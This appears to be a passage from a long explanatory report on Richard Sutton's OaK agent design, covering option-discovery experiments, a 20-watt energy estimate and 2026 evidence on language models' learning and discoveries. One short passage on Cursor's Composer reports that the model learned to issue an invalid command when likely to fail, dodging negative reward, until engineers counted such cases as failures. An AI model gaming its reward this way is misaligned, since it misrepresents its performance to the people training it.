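The agent learned both the option and its model from random wandering. Planning was close to optimal with a model trained for about 20,000 steps, or nearly 300 for each of the 72 cells.

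### Reward-respecting options against three rivals

The largest experiment in the 2022 paper used four rooms, unreliable actions and another gray area. Sutton and colleagues used each of four methods to make four options, then learned models of the options and planned the same way each time.

| Options | How the method makes them | Planning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | People choose the hallways, and the agent learns the most rewarding way to reach them | Fastest |
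| Shortest-path | People choose the hallways, and the agent learns the shortest way to reach them | Second |
| Eigenoptions | The agent works out subgoals from how the cells connect | Third |
| Option-critic | Options start out random, and the agent adjusts them to increase the main reward | Slowest of the four |

Planning with actions alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions, then overtook it and ended at a slightly higher value than every other method. This higher final value may not mean much, because the researchers measured progress by the planner's own estimate of the starting cell's value, and some of these estimates ended up higher than any policy could achieve.

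The comparison is fair in one respect, because Marlos Machado, one of the paper's authors, had helped invent eigenoptions. But the gray areas favor options that respect reward. In a grid without penalties, the most rewarding way to a hallway would usually be the shortest, and the top two methods would produce nearly the same options. The option-critic was also at a disadvantage because it had learned good behavior mainly along its usual routes, while the planner updated cells everywhere in the grid.

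People supplied a great deal in these experiments:

- The agent had one feature for each cell, so it didn't have to construct any.
- The researchers picked the hallway features for the subtasks and set the bonus weights to 1.
- The planner drew its starting cells from a complete list of cells.
- The agent finished learning its options before it learned their models, and finished the models before it planned.

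Sutton and colleagues describe feature-based subtasks as arguably the most novel and "most unproved" of the paper's ideas. These subtasks reduce the problem of finding options to choosing features, which the paper leaves for later work.

### Which options make planning faster

Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, tried to discover options without relying on hand-picked hallways. The computation needed for planning depends on the number of sweeps and on how many choices the planner evaluates in each situation. Adding two options to four actions increases the computation per sweep by 50%, so the options reduce total computation only if they cut the number of sweeps by more than a third.

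Their method looks for a set of options that maximizes

expected reward − c × (number of options considered on the way to the goal)

The total covers many tasks. With only one task, the best option would be a complete solution to it, which would rarely help with anything else. When there are more tasks than options, a good option has to be a part that several solutions share.

The test used another four-room grid, with a penalty of 1 per step. The agent had four actions and two adjustable options, and c was 0.2, so each decision added a penalty of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. Reaching a goal ten steps away by single actions would give a total penalty of 10 + 12 = 22. If one option covered the first eight steps, the agent would make only three decisions, and the total would be 10 + 3.6 = 13.6.

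After training on 20 goals, the agent found one option that went clockwise through the rooms and one that went counterclockwise. Both stopped at the entrances to rooms, much like two options designed by people for comparison. The agent then learned models of its options and planned routes to 16 other goals. In the best runs, planning took as little computation as with the human-designed options.

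With eight adjustable options, planning took a great deal of computation in many runs because the planner had to evaluate all eight in every state. Wan and Sutton greatly reduced the computation by having the agent also learn where each option was worth considering. OaK will need something similar to plan with thousands of options.

Learning the options took 100 million steps in a grid of about 100 cells, so they would have to be useful in many later plans to be worth the effort. Wan and Sutton also supplied the tasks and the number of options, and their method stores a separate entry for every cell. The earlier paper *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) looked for the smallest set of options that keeps planning below a chosen number of sweeps.

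Careful selection may not always be necessary. McGill University's lecture slides *More on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describe a simulated warehouse with eight kinds of goods and room for 500 items. Hand-made options, such as ordering nothing until stock falls below a threshold, helped at first but ended up slightly worse than single actions. Planning toward 100 randomly chosen stock levels worked much better than either. This gives some support to OaK's preference for generating candidates and testing them. However, the planner already had a simplified version of the warehouse to work out how to reach each stock level, whereas an OaK agent would have to learn that for itself.

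### Options discovered from pixels

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that an agent can discover useful options. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns from the screen image while it plays. It builds features that change slowly, because these tend to show which region of the game it is in. For each feature, it learns one option that raises the feature and one that lowers it. The main policy chooses among these options and the ordinary actions. As the options take the agent to new places, it learns better features, which lead to new options.

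Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that are hard for reinforcement learning, with the same settings for each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, its median score after 200 million frames was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. It beat two established agents that learn without a model and did about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a model and gathers experience from several copies of the game at once. In Pitfall!, none of the agents scored above zero.

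A shorter test compared performance with and without options. After 100 million frames, learning options had multiplied the median score by 2.5 and the mean by 1.2, so the benefit varied widely between games.

In Private Eye, one option learned to navigate streets and parks for almost two minutes. Early in training, it already led the agent to a gun that the player needs. Reaching the gun without the option takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. In Montezuma's Revenge, options learned in the first room used ropes and avoided skulls in rooms that the agent had never visited.

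These results are good evidence that an agent can build its own features and options together. They provide no evidence about planning, because Wayfarer doesn't learn models of its options. Its options would also be awkward to model, since each has a fixed chance of stopping at every step and could end almost anywhere along its route. Wayfarer stores and replays its experience, which Oak Lab wants to avoid.

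Wayfarer's options, like eigenoptions, pursue their features without regard to the game's reward. Planning with eigenoptions worked poorly in the 2022 grid, but the two results are compatible because an option that ignores reward can be excellent for exploration and still be a bad step in a plan, for example if it takes the agent somewhere new but loses a lot of reward on the way.

### Does any system learn a model and plan with it?

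In Sutton's 2022 experiments, agents learned models of actions and options and then planned with them, although only in small grids. His remark to Sequoia Capital's hosts that the field has no examples of this is therefore wrong if taken literally, and he himself hinted that there might be a counterexample.

MuZero and the Dreamer systems are much larger examples. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, published by DeepMind in 2019, introduced MuZero, which learns to predict the consequences of moves and searches ahead with those predictions. It matched AlphaZero in the three board games, even though AlphaZero searched with the actual rules. The Dreamer systems learn a model and train their policies on experience generated by the model. This fits Sutton's definition of planning, which is using a model to improve a policy or value function. Some researchers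 reserve the word for looking ahead before each move, which Dreamer doesn't do.

Javed's narrower claim, that nobody does this with "self-discovered abstractions", is more defensible. MuZero and Dreamer do discover abstractions of a kind, because they learn their own internal descriptions of a situation, but their models predict one step at a time. Javed wants models of longer units of behavior that the agent discovers itself, which in OaK are options.

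Even this version of Javed's claim has exceptions in small worlds. Wan and Sutton's agent found its own options, learned models of them and planned with the models. The eigenoptions in the four-room comparison also came from the agent's experience rather than from a person. The claim seems to hold for large problems, where nobody has yet combined these steps without substantial help.

The closest attempt is AgentOWL, from *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026). AgentOWL learns options and a model of their effects together, and a new option can use older ones as steps. The model predicts which goals will be satisfied when an option ends. AgentOWL practices inside this model to find a promising sequence of options, then tries that sequence in the real game.

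On three Atari games and a block-stacking task, AgentOWL eventually mastered more goals than agents without such a model. The model also helped it cope with new situations. When it started Private Eye from an unfamiliar place, it succeeded at three known goals 2%, 1% and 26% of the time. After it learned one more option, which led back to the usual start, it succeeded at all three every time without further practice on them.

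However, AgentOWL had a lot of help from people and a language model. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. For the Atari games, the researchers chose the goals, such as touching a particular object, and ordered them by difficulty. A language model suggests intermediate goals and writes the short programs that make up the world model. AgentOWL's success is therefore evidence that planning with option models works, but not that an agent can discover its own abstractions.

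The NeurIPS abstract for Sutton's OaK talk mentions many separate works that contribute to the design. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that runs the whole FC-STOMP sequence. The table shows what the closest candidates leave out.

| Work | Features | Subtasks | Options | Option models | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting subtasks | Supplied | Follow a formula, for hand-picked features | Learned | Learned | Yes |
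| Wan and Sutton | Supplied | Supplied as tasks | Learned | Learned | Yes |
| Wayfarer | Learned | Follow from the learned features | Learned | None | No |
| AgentOWL | Supplied | Supplied, with suggestions from a language model | Learned | Learned | Yes |

Adding option models to Wayfarer would fill most of the gap, and Lintunen and Machado list planning with discovered options as future work. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers an alternative, arguing that planning with policies that take a goal as input can partly replace the search for separate options.

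### Errors that build up in learned models

A planner that uses a learned model feeds each prediction into the next. If a single-step model is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the plan, a 100-step plan will be right only 37% of the time. Ten options of ten steps each would cover the same plan with only ten predictions. If each prediction were right 95% of the time, the plan would succeed 60% of the time, but at 90% the options would bring no improvement.

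*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of this area, also concludes that options reduce the accumulation of errors but don't eliminate it. One reason is that an agent learning an option model corrects its prediction for one position using its own prediction for the next, as it does with value estimates. If each of ten positions on the way to the charger adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the prediction from the farthest position will be off by 0.1. These errors can build up more over longer options, so very long options aren't necessarily the safest to plan with.

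To guard against bad predictions, AgentOWL relies on the plan from its model at first and gradually switches to a policy learned from real experience. The model therefore speeds up learning, but the finished policy doesn't depend on it. An OaK agent would keep planning for as long as it runs, so it couldn't phase out its model.

Joining predictions together is also difficult because the next option may depend on details that the model doesn't predict. AgentOWL's model predicts only which goals will be satisfied after an option, and not, for example, where an enemy will be standing. AgentOWL fills in such details from similar situations in its memory, which may not match the present one. OaK's proposed models lose details differently, by predicting average features. The 1999 paper proved that plans made with options achieve their predicted value if the models are correct. It warned that this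 guarantee generally fails when the planner also simplifies its description of the situation, which any agent in a big world has to do.

Option models also become outdated when the options change. When AgentOWL trains higher-level options, it therefore ignores episodes that involve an unreliable, barely trained option below them. Without this precaution, it generally learned fewer skills or needed more experience, although the precaution made little difference in Private Eye. These results are some of the first direct evidence that several levels of options can learn at the same time, at least with fewer than 100 goals and a precaution like this one.

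### Which features deserve a subtask

The 2022 paper's recommendation to choose features whose weights vary is sensible but incomplete. The weight of "at the charger" changes as the robot's battery empties, so that feature qualifies. The weight of the flickering corridor light also changes, so the light qualifies too, unless a small learned step size keeps its weight close to zero.

The robot also can't control the light, so a subtask to make it flicker would waste time. A slowly changing feature in Wayfarer might likewise represent a countdown timer or passing traffic, which no option can influence. Wayfarer therefore also trains its feature network to identify, from two screens a short time apart, which action the agent took after the earlier one. This favors features that the agent's actions affect, and Lintunen and Machado found that it improved the scores.

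In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) examine how many features a subtask should include. Many methods define a subgoal as an entire situation, so each option is useful in few circumstances and the agent needs an enormous number of options. With 20 on-or-off features, there are over a million possible situations, but only 20 single features and 190 pairs. Their method picks a small set of relevant features for each subgoal. It explored quickly in three environments where the agent sees images and rewards are rare, including Montezuma's Revenge.

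OaK's record-keeping is supposed to evaluate a feature by whether the resulting option improves the agent's plans, but none of these methods does this. The evidence would have to pass from the planner back through the model, the option and the subtask to the feature. Sutton and colleagues proposed this kind of feedback in 2022 but noted that it would depend on methods for controlling the planner's search that were "yet to be invented".

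## An energy estimate for the 20-watt agent

An OaK agent would make predictions, learn and plan all at once, and Oak Lab wants it to do so on very little power. According to BetaKit, the company's "holy grail" is a trillion-parameter agent that "learns and plans in real time with 20 watts of energy", a phrase quoted by The Decoder. A watt is one joule per second, so the agent could use 20 joules each second. The Next Web notes that the human brain runs on roughly the same power. The brain is evidence that intelligence at 20 watts is physically possible, but not that computer chips can achieve it soon.

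### Sutton's hundredfold improvement

Javed told Sequoia Capital's hosts that the goal is "impossible" with current technology. He thinks just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects the goal to become possible in five to ten years, with better hardware and the right algorithms.

Sutton supported this with Moore's law. He said that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves by two orders of magnitude in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. His arithmetic is right, since ten years allow 6.7 doublings, or a factor of about 100. Five years allow only 3.3 doublings, or a factor of about 10, so the early end of Javed's range requires an agent that runs on about 200 watts today. When asked whether 2,000 watts was feasible now, Javed said he thought they could do better with the right algorithm.

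AI chips have improved more slowly than Sutton assumed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, although improving 40% a year would double efficiency in about 2.1 years. The table includes both figures.

| Doubling time | Gain in 5 years | Gain in 10 years | Power today that would fall to 20 watts in 10 years |
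|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (Sutton) | 10× | 102× | 2,000 watts |
| 2.1 years (40% a year) | 5.4× | 29× | 580 watts |
| 2.7 years | 3.6× | 13× | 260 watts |

At 40% a year, a hundredfold gain would take almost 14 years. Sutton's rate is closer to the trend in performance per dollar, which has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But cheaper chips don't necessarily use less energy.

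Individual designs can beat the trend. According to Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI*, OpenAI reported that its Jalapeño chip delivered up to 1.9 times the performance per watt of the Nvidia Blackwell systems the company tested. But some of the past gains came from shortening numbers from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten them further.

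### Memory improves more slowly than chips

For a very large network, moving weights between memory and processor takes far more energy than calculating with them. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists the energy that operations take on one generation of chips. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 0.07 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching 8 bits from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about 44. Most AI chips in data centers use HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor.

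The energy HBM needs per bit is falling slowly. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates that the newest generation, HBM4, uses 3.7% to 9.5% less energy to read a bit than the previous generation at the same speed. The manufacturer Micron advertises a 20% improvement. The two generations came out three years apart, in 2023 and 2026 (Ma and Patterson, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026). Even if every new generation brought a 20% improvement, memory would become only about twice as efficient in ten years. Sutton's hundredfold gain would therefore have to come mostly from moving fewer bits or moving them a much shorter distance.

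### The energy of one learning step

Published figures for recent HBM range from about 3 to 7 picojoules per bit. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 for the previous generation, and Ma and Patterson's figures for HBM4 work out at about 3. At 4 picojoules per bit, reading a trillion 8-bit weights once takes

10¹² weights × 8 bits × 4 × 10⁻¹² joules = 32 joules

This prediction alone uses the agent's entire energy budget for 1.6 seconds. To learn, the agent must also write back the new weights, and with IDBD it must read and write a step size and a trace for every weight. It therefore moves seven values per weight, with one read for the prediction and three reads and three writes for the update. The table assumes that a write takes as much energy as a read.

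| What the agent does with every weight | Energy, 8-bit numbers | Time at 20 watts | Energy, 32-bit numbers | Time at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict only | 32 J | 1.6 s | 128 J | 6.4 s |
| Predict and learn with plain SGD | 96 J | 4.8 s | 384 J | 19.2 s |
| Predict and learn with IDBD | 224 J | 11.2 s | 896 J | 44.8 s |

The 8-bit columns are probably too optimistic for learning. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the tiny changes Sutton wants for most weights would often round to zero.

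Whether these times are acceptable depends on what "real time" means. A cleaning robot that makes a decision every ten minutes has 12,000 joules per decision, enough for 53 complete updates with 8-bit numbers. A robot that acts ten times a second has only 2 joules per action, and would need 2,240 watts to update everything at each step. That is close to Sutton's starting point of 2,000 watts, which is therefore reasonable for a fast agent with 8-bit numbers, at least in terms of memory traffic. The difficulty is then reducing the power a hundredfold, to 20 watts.

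### Using only part of the network

If the agent used and updated only 1% of its weights at each step, the 224 joules would fall to 2.24, and 20 watts would be enough for about nine steps per second. Some language models already save energy in a similar way when they make predictions. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GLM-5 reads only about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token when it serves one user. At 4 picojoules per bit, that takes 0.67 joules, so 20 watts would be enough to read the weights for about 30 tokens per second. But GLM-5's weights are frozen, so it doesn't have to write them back to memory.

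Small step sizes alone don't save this energy, because the processor still has to fetch a weight and write it back to change it by a millionth. To save energy, it has to identify in advance which weights it can skip. With IDBD, when a feature is 0, its weight, step size and trace all stay the same, so the processor can skip them. An agent whose features are mostly 0 could therefore learn using little energy, with no change to the algorithm. UMass Amherst describes another design, ANT, that updates only the neurons needed at each step. The university expects that this can cut energy use by orders of magnitude.

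The active weights also have to be stored together. Ma and Patterson list 32 bytes as the smallest amount that HBM4 can read at once, which is 32 weights of 8 bits each. If the active 1% were scattered at random, about 28% of these 32-byte blocks would contain at least one active weight. The processor would have to read all of those blocks, so the hundredfold saving would shrink to less than fourfold. Language models like GLM-5 avoid this by dividing their weights into large groups called experts and using a few at a time. An agent that keeps inventing features would need to keep reorganizing its memory to store active weights together, which also takes energy.

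### Moving memory closer to the processor

Shorter connections save energy too. In slides from a panel at Stanford (2026), Ralph Wittig of the chip company AMD gave approximate figures of 12 picojoules per bit for memory elsewhere on the circuit board, 3.5 for HBM, and 0.2 for memory bonded directly on top of the processor. At the same event, Sudeep Bhoja of the chip company d-Matrix reported 0.35 picojoules per bit in a working test chip. The next table uses Bhoja's figure and assumes IDBD with 8-bit numbers.

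| Weights used per step | Energy per bit | Energy per step | Steps per second at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 pJ | 224 J | 0.09 |
| All | 0.35 pJ | 19.6 J | 1 |
| 1%, stored together | 4 pJ | 2.24 J | 9 |
| 1%, stored together | 0.35 pJ | 0.2 J | 100 |

With both improvements, memory traffic would no longer rule out a 20-watt agent that acts many times a second. Even with 32-bit numbers, the agent could take about 25 steps per second. This makes Javed's expectation plausible in principle, but it depends on a learning algorithm that works well while leaving 99% of the network untouched, and nobody has demonstrated one at this scale.

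The low figures for bonded memory may cover only the connection, not the memory cells. *RPU* estimates that activating the rows of cells adds 0.18 picojoules per bit even when the processor reads them in order. A test chip would also hold far less than the 3 terabytes that this agent would need for its weights, step sizes and traces. *RPU* also proposes a form of HBM that needs only 1.45 picojoules per bit, but each unit holds 768 megabytes, so the agent would need almost 4,000 of them.

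A more radical option is to put small processors inside the memory chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that this moves five to ten times as many bits per watt as standard memory. The software would have to divide the network into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, which they consider too hard for language models in data centers. They think it could work in mobile devices, which run smaller models. Even with this hardware, memory would still use most of the energy. *Sangam* (2025) estimates that computation and communication together use only about 5% to 20% of the energy when a 7-billion-parameter language model runs on this kind of hardware.

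### Storing the weights

Javed's remark about storage is harder to check, because most published figures describe memory running at full speed. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a terabyte of the low-power memory used in phones would draw about 190 watts at full speed, and a terabyte of HBM4 would draw more than 800. Idle memory draws much less, but ordinary memory chips still use power to refresh their contents, which they would otherwise lose.

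Flash memory keeps its contents without power. Ma and Patterson recommend a fast new form of it for language models, and two stacks of it would hold a trillion 8-bit weights. However, flash wears out when rewritten too often, so they suggest it only for data that rarely changes, such as frozen weights. Oak Lab's agent would change its weights continually. It could perhaps keep its most stable weights in flash if learned step sizes reliably identified them.

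### Language models in use

A language model in a data center runs on much more powerful hardware, but many people share that hardware. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. The 20-watt agent would use that much in 108 seconds. In a day it would use 480 watt-hours, as much as 800 such messages, so the chatbot uses less energy for someone who asks a few questions a day.

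The comparison favors Oak Lab more when the language model does longer work. The International Energy Agency's 2026 estimates, quoted on the blog skybrian, are about 1.1 watt-hours of chip electricity for a standard request to an AI agent and about 50 for one with reasoning. Ten requests with reasoning would use slightly more than the 20-watt agent uses in a day.

Language models can answer cheaply partly because a processor can read a set of weights once and use them for many people's requests. This wouldn't work for Oak Lab's agents, because each would end up with different weights, so the personal models that Javed wants would be more expensive to run.

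### Training is a separate budget

According to Ostrovsky, training a recent frontier language model takes about 10²⁶ calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 1.4 × 10¹² calculations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, the training would take about 7 × 10¹³ joules, and a 20-watt machine would need 110,000 years to use that much energy. If the hardware were a hundred times more efficient, the training would still take 1,100 years at 20 watts.

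An agent that learned everything on 20 watts would therefore have to learn with vastly less computation than a language model, or know much less. Streaming learning wouldn't close this gap, since language models replay little of their data. However, Sutton expects people to copy robots that have already learned and let the copies continue learning. In that case, the 20-watt figure would cover only the energy an agent uses after release, and its developers would have to report the earlier energy separately for a fair comparison.

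### What the estimate leaves out

The figures above cover only the movement of weights and the values stored with them. *TokenJoule* (2026), a method for estimating the energy use of language models, adds the static power that chips draw even when idle. A few watts of static power would matter to an agent limited to 20 watts. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) also multiplies memory energy by an inefficiency factor, fitted to measurements, to account for delays and the memory controller's work.

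Learning also requires more arithmetic than prediction. IDBD needs about six multiplications for each weight, which would take around 9 picojoules at 32 bits. That is negligible compared with the 896 picojoules needed to move the data with HBM, but not compared with the 78 needed with bonded memory. Today's graphics chips would use more energy for this arithmetic, because according to *TokenJoule* they spend roughly 18 times as much energy on this kind of operation as on the matrix calculations they are built for.

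The rest of the machine also needs power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes only about 40% of the power in AI data centers to the graphics chips. A 20-watt device would need little cooling, but a robot would still need power for its cameras and motors.

OaK would add to the total. Eligibility traces require at least one more stored number per weight, which raises the energy of a full 8-bit update from 224 to 288 joules. Planning could add much more. If the agent made ten planning updates for every real step, each using as much energy as learning from experience, it would need eleven times as much energy per step. The best case in the table would then fall from 100 steps per second to about nine.

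## What language models in use show about Sutton's claims

The case for Oak Lab's design depends partly on what language models can't do. Sutton considers them a "dead end" for superintelligence, The Tech reported, but on Sequoia Capital's podcast he also called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and guessed that skillful use of language is 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He thinks they can't learn after release, make discoveries on their own, or plan with abstractions they have formed themselves. New evidence on all these claims appeared in 2026, and some of it contradicts them.

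### Can a model with fixed weights learn?

Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that "doesn't learn at all anymore". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in September 2025, summarized his argument that no amount of scaling will be enough because language models can't learn on the job, and that an architecture that learns continually will make them obsolete.

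The main counterexample is in-context learning. In 2020, researchers showed that a large language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Suppose a user tells a model that "blick" means a charging dock and "dax" means a closed door, then asks it to describe a corridor with both words. The model predicts each word from everything in its context, so the definitions shape its answer even though they weren't in its training data. It doesn't retain them after the conversation ends.

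Since 2023, developers have made such learning last longer by having agents save lessons, facts and procedures, and load them into later contexts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for these agents, uses one formula for learning with and without changes to the weights:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the agent stores outside them, e is its latest experience, and U is the procedure for learning from that experience. An OaK agent would change θ continually. A released language model with a memory changes only s, which still counts as learning under this definition.

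Sutton has a better argument than one about the definition of a word. When Sonya Huang asked him whether changing a small number of weights would be enough, he answered that a great deal of structure and many new concepts formed while the model's weights were being trained, and that this should not happen just once. Notes can give a model new facts, but the model has to interpret them with concepts it already has.

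Huang then suggested keeping shared skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed agreed that context is useful, but insisted that the weights must also be able to change. They therefore disagree about how much a model can do with context and notes alone, which researchers began to measure in 2026.

### How much frozen models gain from experience

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each agent in two ways. In one, it carried its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it started each problem fresh. They then calculated

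gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

This separates learning from ability, because a strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero.

In one of the six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent may explore with up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. A perfect score means using no queries, so an agent that needs 12 queries when it starts fresh and 9 with experience has a gain of 3 ÷ 12, or 25%.

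That is about as well as any system did across the six tasks. Keeping the whole history in the context worked better than systems designed to manage memory. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context, and gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. ACE, which maintains a written playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run.

This casts some doubt on the idea that better notes will replace weight updates. An agent that runs for years can't keep its whole history in its context. A robot that takes a picture every ten minutes would collect more than 50,000 a year, so it would eventually have to select and summarize, and these agents did worse when they did that. Asawa and colleagues also found that agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, and that even those with the full history relied too much on their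 most recent problems.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses tasks closer to office work. More than 50 professionals in fields such as finance, law and engineering wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each. Later assignments build on what the agent should have learned in earlier ones, and the agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. Its weights stay frozen, but it keeps its notes and skills.

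The best system was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5. It passed 286 of the 600 assignments (47.7%) and finished 28 of the 120 sequences (23.3%). One failure ends a sequence and forfeits the assignments after it, so the 600 include assignments the system never attempted. It failed one assignment in each of the other 92 sequences, so it attempted 378 and passed 76% of them.

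These percentages measure ability and learning together, since a stronger model would pass more assignments without learning anything. The test also compares agents given one attempt with agents that get feedback after a failure and can try again. The second attempt raised the median system's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points, or about 32 assignments. Part of that gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the feedback.

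Sutton's "doesn't learn at all" is too strong, but frozen models achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement on tasks designed to reward learning. None of the systems that Asawa and colleagues list updates its weights, so the results don't show whether updating them would work better. Oak Lab's approach still needs a comparison of this kind. Newer models have also replaced the ones Asawa and colleagues tested.

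Patel later argued that in-context learning could be a forerunner of continual learning. According to Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he noted that developers never set out to build in-context learning, which emerged during training. Models might learn to learn over longer periods in the same way if information could flow from one context to the next. He also suggested giving a model a tool for fine-tuning itself and using reinforcement learning to reward it for using it well. This second proposal would change the model's weights, so Patel concedes part of Sutton's point while keeping the language model.

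### Cursor's models, which do change after release

Cursor already updates the weights of two models from what its users do. One is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

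0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by staying silent unless the chance is above 25%.

The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions to it and computes the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, but users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mainly learned which suggestions to leave out.

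The other model, Composer, is an agent that writes and edits whole pieces of code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns billions of tokens of use into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing has become much worse. In a comparison with real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

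Javed accepts both models as examples of continual learning, but doesn't "want to fight with 100,000 other people" over what his copy learns. Cursor's experience supports him on the technical problem. Its engineers found the feedback so noisy that they needed large batches to make progress, and one programmer would supply far too little feedback. They are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would be closer to the one copy per person that Javed wants.

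Javed leaves out an advantage of pooling lessons across users. A lesson from one user can help all the others the same day, whereas a robot learning alone has to make each mistake itself.

People also do much of the maintenance that Sutton wants an agent to do for itself. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one whenever it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a negative reward. The engineers noticed and began counting these examples as failures.

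### Sutton's argument about discovery

In a speech in June 2026, Sutton argued that generative AI trained by supervised learning can't make real discoveries. Supervised learning here means learning to reproduce examples, such as the next word of a text. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his reasons. Discovery takes three steps:

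1. Variation: produce different candidates.
2. Evaluation: find out which are good.
3. Selective retention: keep the good ones and build on them.

Generative models can do the first of the three steps. Sutton says that when their output is good, it is usually because the source material was good, and that they can't evaluate new output. Without evaluation, a new idea "flickers away and is lost". Oak Lab's method for finding features, generate and test, is based on the same three steps.

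Sutton limits this to what he calls ordinary generative AI. He thinks several systems are already capable of "true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, and even Claude Code, which is built on a language model. Each has some way to evaluate what it produces. A Go program can estimate whether a move improves its chances, and a coding agent can run a program to see whether it works.

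Sutton's argument therefore depends mostly on the words "by supervised learning." Developers first train leading language models on text, then use reinforcement learning to reward them for correct answers or working programs. Cursor's engineers describe practice in simulated coding environments as the main way to train models like Composer. Hardly any leading model in 2026 was trained only by supervised learning, so Sutton's claim, taken literally, doesn't apply to the systems most people would want to test it on.

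The claim may be too strong even for purely supervised models. The text they learn from includes referees' reports, corrected proofs and arguments about which theory fits the evidence. A model that learns to predict this text well might acquire some ability to evaluate ideas by imitating critics, though it may do so badly when an idea is far from anything in its training data.

### The proofs of 2026

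In the months after the speech, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

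On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In early December, Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* explains that the answer is a counterexample, so the model had to construct a mathematical object that nobody had found.

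These are discoveries by ordinary standards, and they rule out the broad version of Sutton's claim, that language models can only recombine what people have written. The discoveries are consistent with the narrow version, because the models had reinforcement learning and often a proof checker. A proof checker such as Lean can do all of the evaluation, in Sutton's sense, because it determines whether a proof is valid.

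The OpenAI results are harder to attribute to an outside checker alone. The Xena Project reported in November that only about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check. For the rest, the model or OpenAI's staff had to judge the arguments, and it is unclear how much each did. The judging missed a sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts after a day, according to Retraction Watch. The manuscripts are therefore only weak evidence that the model can evaluate its own ideas.

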